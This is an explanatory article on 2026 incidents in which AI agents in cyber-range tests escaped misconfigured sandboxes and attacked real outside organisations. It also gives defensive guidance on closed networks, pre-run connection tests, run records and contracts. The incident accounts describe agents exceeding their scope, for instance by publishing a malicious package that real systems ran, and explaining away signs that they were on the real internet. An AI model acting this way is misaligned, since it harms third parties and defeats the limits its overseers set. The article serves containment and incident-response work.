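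All six runs were capture-the-flag challenges. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The machines did have internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. In one run, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

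The other companies gave similar accounts.

| Company | Date of disclosure | Model | Outside organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 30 | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an internal research model | Three |
| OpenAI | August 4 | Not named | One website |
| Meta | August 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 | One company |
| Google | September 18 | A Gemini model | Three companies |

OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular informed it on July 29, and that OpenAI's models had also been told they had no internet access. Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google's tests were in May, and it confirmed them only after a report in The Wall Street Journal. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google hadn't considered public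 disclosure necessary because the intrusions caused no harm.

Adding up the last column could count the same organisation twice. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, says that models from several customers attacked the same real domain. Irregular had invented a company name for one scenario, and its background check had missed a little-known website with the same name. It says the disclosures share one underlying issue from a single scenario. But Anthropic describes three different scenarios, all with the open network, and the matching name explains only one of them. The Record notes that Irregular gave no total number of incidents.

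Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It revised this assessment in September, after further tests suggested that the models had explained away clear signs that they were on the real internet. Even so, Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### Why repeatable environments repeated the fault

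A team can reproduce a wrong network rule as faithfully as a right one. If the Compose file in the section on Inspect left out `internal: true`, both machines would have internet access in every run, and neither the scores nor the image digests would reveal the mistake. If the configuration for a Terraform range had a similar mistake, `terraform plan` would report no changes, because the network would match the faulty file.

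A correct file can also fail to produce the network it specifies. Kubernetes accepts network rules even on a cluster that has no software to enforce them, so an engineer can apply a rule meant to block internet access, see no error and still have a sandbox with access. In Anthropic's case, the prompt contradicted the actual network setup, and nobody had compared the two.

Reusing an environment also spreads its faults. Irregular used its scenarios to test models from several companies, so one mistake affected all of them. Ranges built by hand for each customer would have been harder to compare, but a mistake in one might not have affected the others.

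Looking for the fault in the agents' behaviour was difficult because the attacks were rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who read 1,000 complete transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 10 percent chance of seeing an attack:

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095.$$

The reviewer would have had to read about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. But the open connection existed whether or not an agent used it, so one attempt to reach an outside server could have revealed it before the first run.

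### Closing the network and testing it

A team can guard against this kind of fault as follows:

1. Block all outgoing traffic by default and list the exceptions.
2. Keep these network rules in version control with the rest of the environment.
3. Before each run, test the connections from inside every machine in the sandbox.
4. Don't start the agent if any result differs from the specification.
5. Give fictional targets names that nobody can register.

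Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use sandboxes that by default connect only to the model's own service, and to verify this before every evaluation (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The company admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

On Kubernetes, this file covers the first two steps for the small range:

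```
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: range-egress
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
    - to:
        - podSelector:
            matchLabels: {role: victim}
      ports:
        - {protocol: TCP, port: 80}
```

The empty `podSelector` applies the rule to every pod in the range's section of the cluster. The rule allows these pods to connect only to the victim's web server on port 80. The file's commit identifies the rules that a run was meant to have. But Kubernetes combines the permissions from all the policies that apply to a pod, so another file can allow a connection that this one does not.

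The third and fourth steps therefore test the finished network. In simplified form, the harness might run this before it starts the agent:

```
checks = [
    # from       to                   port  should connect
    ("attacker", "<victim address>",    80, True),
    ("victim",   "<victim address>",    80, True),
    ("attacker", "<outside address>",  443, False),
    ("victim",   "<outside address>",  443, False),
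]
for source, target, port, expected in checks:
    if can_connect(source, target, port) != expected:
        stop_run(source, target, port)
```

The outside address should belong to a server that the testers control, so that they can confirm it is running and check its log for connections. A fuller test would also try DNS lookups, both IPv4 and IPv6, and any proxy, because a rule may block one route and leave another open.

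The checks that should succeed are just as important. If the testing program is missing from a machine, every connection fails, and a test that looked only for blocked connections would pass.

The acceptance checks for a cyber range help protect other people's systems as well as the score. In two of the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude turned to outside systems after it had trouble reaching its intended target. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each challenge is solvable, because agents that can't reach their target often look for other ways to finish.

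A network can change after it has been tested, and the runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic has added a classifier that watches for attempts to probe or leave the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is useful because connection tests can't reveal an unknown flaw in a service the agent is allowed to use. Anthropic also asks testers to let the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.

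The prompt needs to be accurate too. Anthropic recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" over claims such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is open by mistake, the claim is false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated, while the instruction still applies. However, *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

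### Names for fictional targets

Irregular plans to recheck its invented names before each run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. Reserved names avoid most of this work. Nobody can register a public domain ending in `.test`, `.example` or `.invalid`, so `payroll.test` can't become a real company's website. However, such a name reveals to the agent that it's in a test, which may change its behaviour. The ending `.internal`, reserved for private networks, looks more natural on an office server but odd on a public website. Testers who need an ordinary-looking name can register the domain themselves and keep it for as long as anyone uses the scenario.

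A sandbox that uses a safe domain name still needs a closed network. In two of Google's three cases, the model searched the web for the fictional company's name and found other companies' login details. A search for "Payroll Ltd" could have the same result even if the target's address ends in `.test`.

### Where containment and reproducibility pull apart

Closing the network serves both aims when the image already contains everything the task needs. It keeps the agent away from other people's systems and stops changes in package indexes or websites from altering the test. It also removes a route to published answers, which probably explains part of the drop in scores under Cursor's stricter SWE-bench harness. Creating a new sandbox for every run serves both aims too.

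Shared package mirrors are harder to judge. Some tasks let the agent choose its own libraries, and no image can hold every package it might choose. A mirror fixed at one date gives every agent the same versions, but untrusted code in every sandbox can contact it. If agents can write to the mirror, one run can leave files for another. If it downloads missing packages on request, it needs its own internet connection. A safer mirror is read-only, has all its packages before the test begins and has no route to the internet. A separate copy for each run would also stop runs from affecting one another, but would need more storage and make runs slower to start.

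Irregular argues that some tests need internet access because real attackers use it and threat scenarios are less realistic without it. Irregular has an interest in defending its methods, but AISI also chose to allow internet access in a cyber-range evaluation that began on July 25, so that agents could find their own tools. AISI found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. OpenAI says two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol model and the rest involved another lab's models. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour.

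A connection test would not have prevented those events, because the network was as specified. The agents had a list of targets but no explicit rules for using the open internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. Willison was surprised that AISI ran these agents without any network restrictions.

As a middle option between an open and a closed network, a team can allow only a short list of websites and record all traffic at a gateway. The recording shows what each agent saw, which helps explain differences between runs. It can't make the runs identical, because the next agent may request a page that wasn't recorded. OSWorld 2.0 instead uses copies of many websites, but someone has to build them, and an agent can find only what the builders included.

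### A record that finds every affected run

Once testers discover a faulty setting, they need to know which earlier runs had it, and this can be hard to establish. In July, Anthropic reviewed the runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, relying on an AI agent's search. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for an independent review by METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems.

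Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9 percent. Claude reviewed those and found no further case of similar severity. This was a search for traces of the fault in what agents had said and done. A provenance record stores the setting itself:

```
run: 48213
started: 2026-11-03T09:14Z
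images: {attacker: sha256:<digest>, victim: sha256:<digest>}
harness: <commit>
network_rules: <commit>
internet_expected: closed
internet_observed: closed
targets: [payroll.test]
model: <version>
safeguards: cyber classifiers off
infrastructure: shared cluster 2
evidence: <location of transcript and network log>
```

If the records are in a database, a short query finds the affected runs:

```
SELECT run FROM runs
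WHERE network_rules = '<faulty commit>'
   OR (internet_expected = 'closed'
       AND internet_observed = 'open');
```

The record has to include both the expected and the observed access. If Irregular had recorded only the intended setting, its records would have listed the affected runs as offline. The observed value comes from the connection test, so it misses any route the test didn't try. If someone later discovers such a route, they can still use the commit to find every run with the same rules. The harness should store the record outside the sandbox, where the agent can't change it.

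Investigators can use the record to identify which runs to examine, but they need the transcript and network log to learn what happened in them. They may also need the sandbox itself, which Inspect normally deletes after scoring. A team could save a snapshot of the sandbox whenever monitoring raises an alarm, and delete the other sandboxes as usual.

### New guidance and the case for contracts

In an August letter, soon after the first disclosures, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's sandboxing, monitoring and approval of reduced safeguards in tests. On October 16, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) released a guide for companies that train or test advanced agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. The guide, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), recommends a strict list of permitted connections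 where possible, a monitored gateway for any access that a test requires, and single-use infrastructure. It also tells testers to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* says the document also covers what to do after an incident, where it advises testers to preserve environments to the extent an investigation needs them and to check that the lists of permitted connections work before restarting any agent. Anthropic's stricter rule requires a check before every evaluation.

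The US practices are voluntary, so a company that wants its testers to follow them has to put them in a contract. A commentary in SC Media proposes three duties for companies that sell AI security tests:

- keep a dated record of each run, with fields much like those above;
- notify every customer whose runs used a faulty configuration, even if the fault came to light in another customer's test;
- on request, check a customer's past runs against that configuration and report the result.

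The main argument for these duties is that customers can't inspect the tester's infrastructure. Anthropic found the open network in its own transcripts, but OpenAI's and Google's models had been in the same tester's environments. Irregular informed OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, so notification can be quick. A smaller customer may not be as close to its tester, but a contract would give it a right to the same information. The duties would also encourage testers to keep records before anything goes wrong, since they can't reliably reconstruct them afterward.

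One objection is the added time, storage and staff work. Irregular's evaluations involve at least thousands of simulations and typically have to be finished within 48 to 72 hours. At 2 KB each, records for all 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review would take up less than 300 MB. A ten-second connection test would add 0.03 percent to a ten-hour run and 1.7 percent to a ten-minute run. The larger burdens are the staff time needed to make every part of the system report its version and the storage needed for long transcripts and network logs.

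Confidentiality is a more serious problem for the transcripts, which can reveal an unreleased model's abilities, the design of a test and weaknesses in a victim's systems. In July, Anthropic planned to release only one transcript, lightly redacted, to protect the affected organisations. Irregular wants customers and testers to agree in advance on rules for sharing such evidence.

The run records need not expose any of this. *SC Media* points out that customers need information only about their own runs, not about one another. A tester could give each configuration a random identifier and include it in the customer's records. If a configuration proved faulty, the tester would send its identifier to all customers, who could search their own records without learning who else had used it. Customers would still have to trust that the tester had assigned the identifiers correctly. An independent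 reviewer could check this under an agreement like METR's with Anthropic, which gives METR access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information.

Too many notifications could also cause customers to miss the important ones. *SC Media* would limit the duty to notify to significant faults in a configuration that the customer's runs used.

The contract should also set how long the tester must keep the records. About seven months passed between the Opus 4.6 incident in January and its discovery in August, so a 90-day minimum would have allowed the tester to delete the evidence. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a December opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, advises organisations attacked by laboratories' agents to keep their audit logs longer too, because a laboratory's warning may arrive months after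 the intrusion. It also criticises the US guidance for addressing the laboratories and leaving out these organisations.
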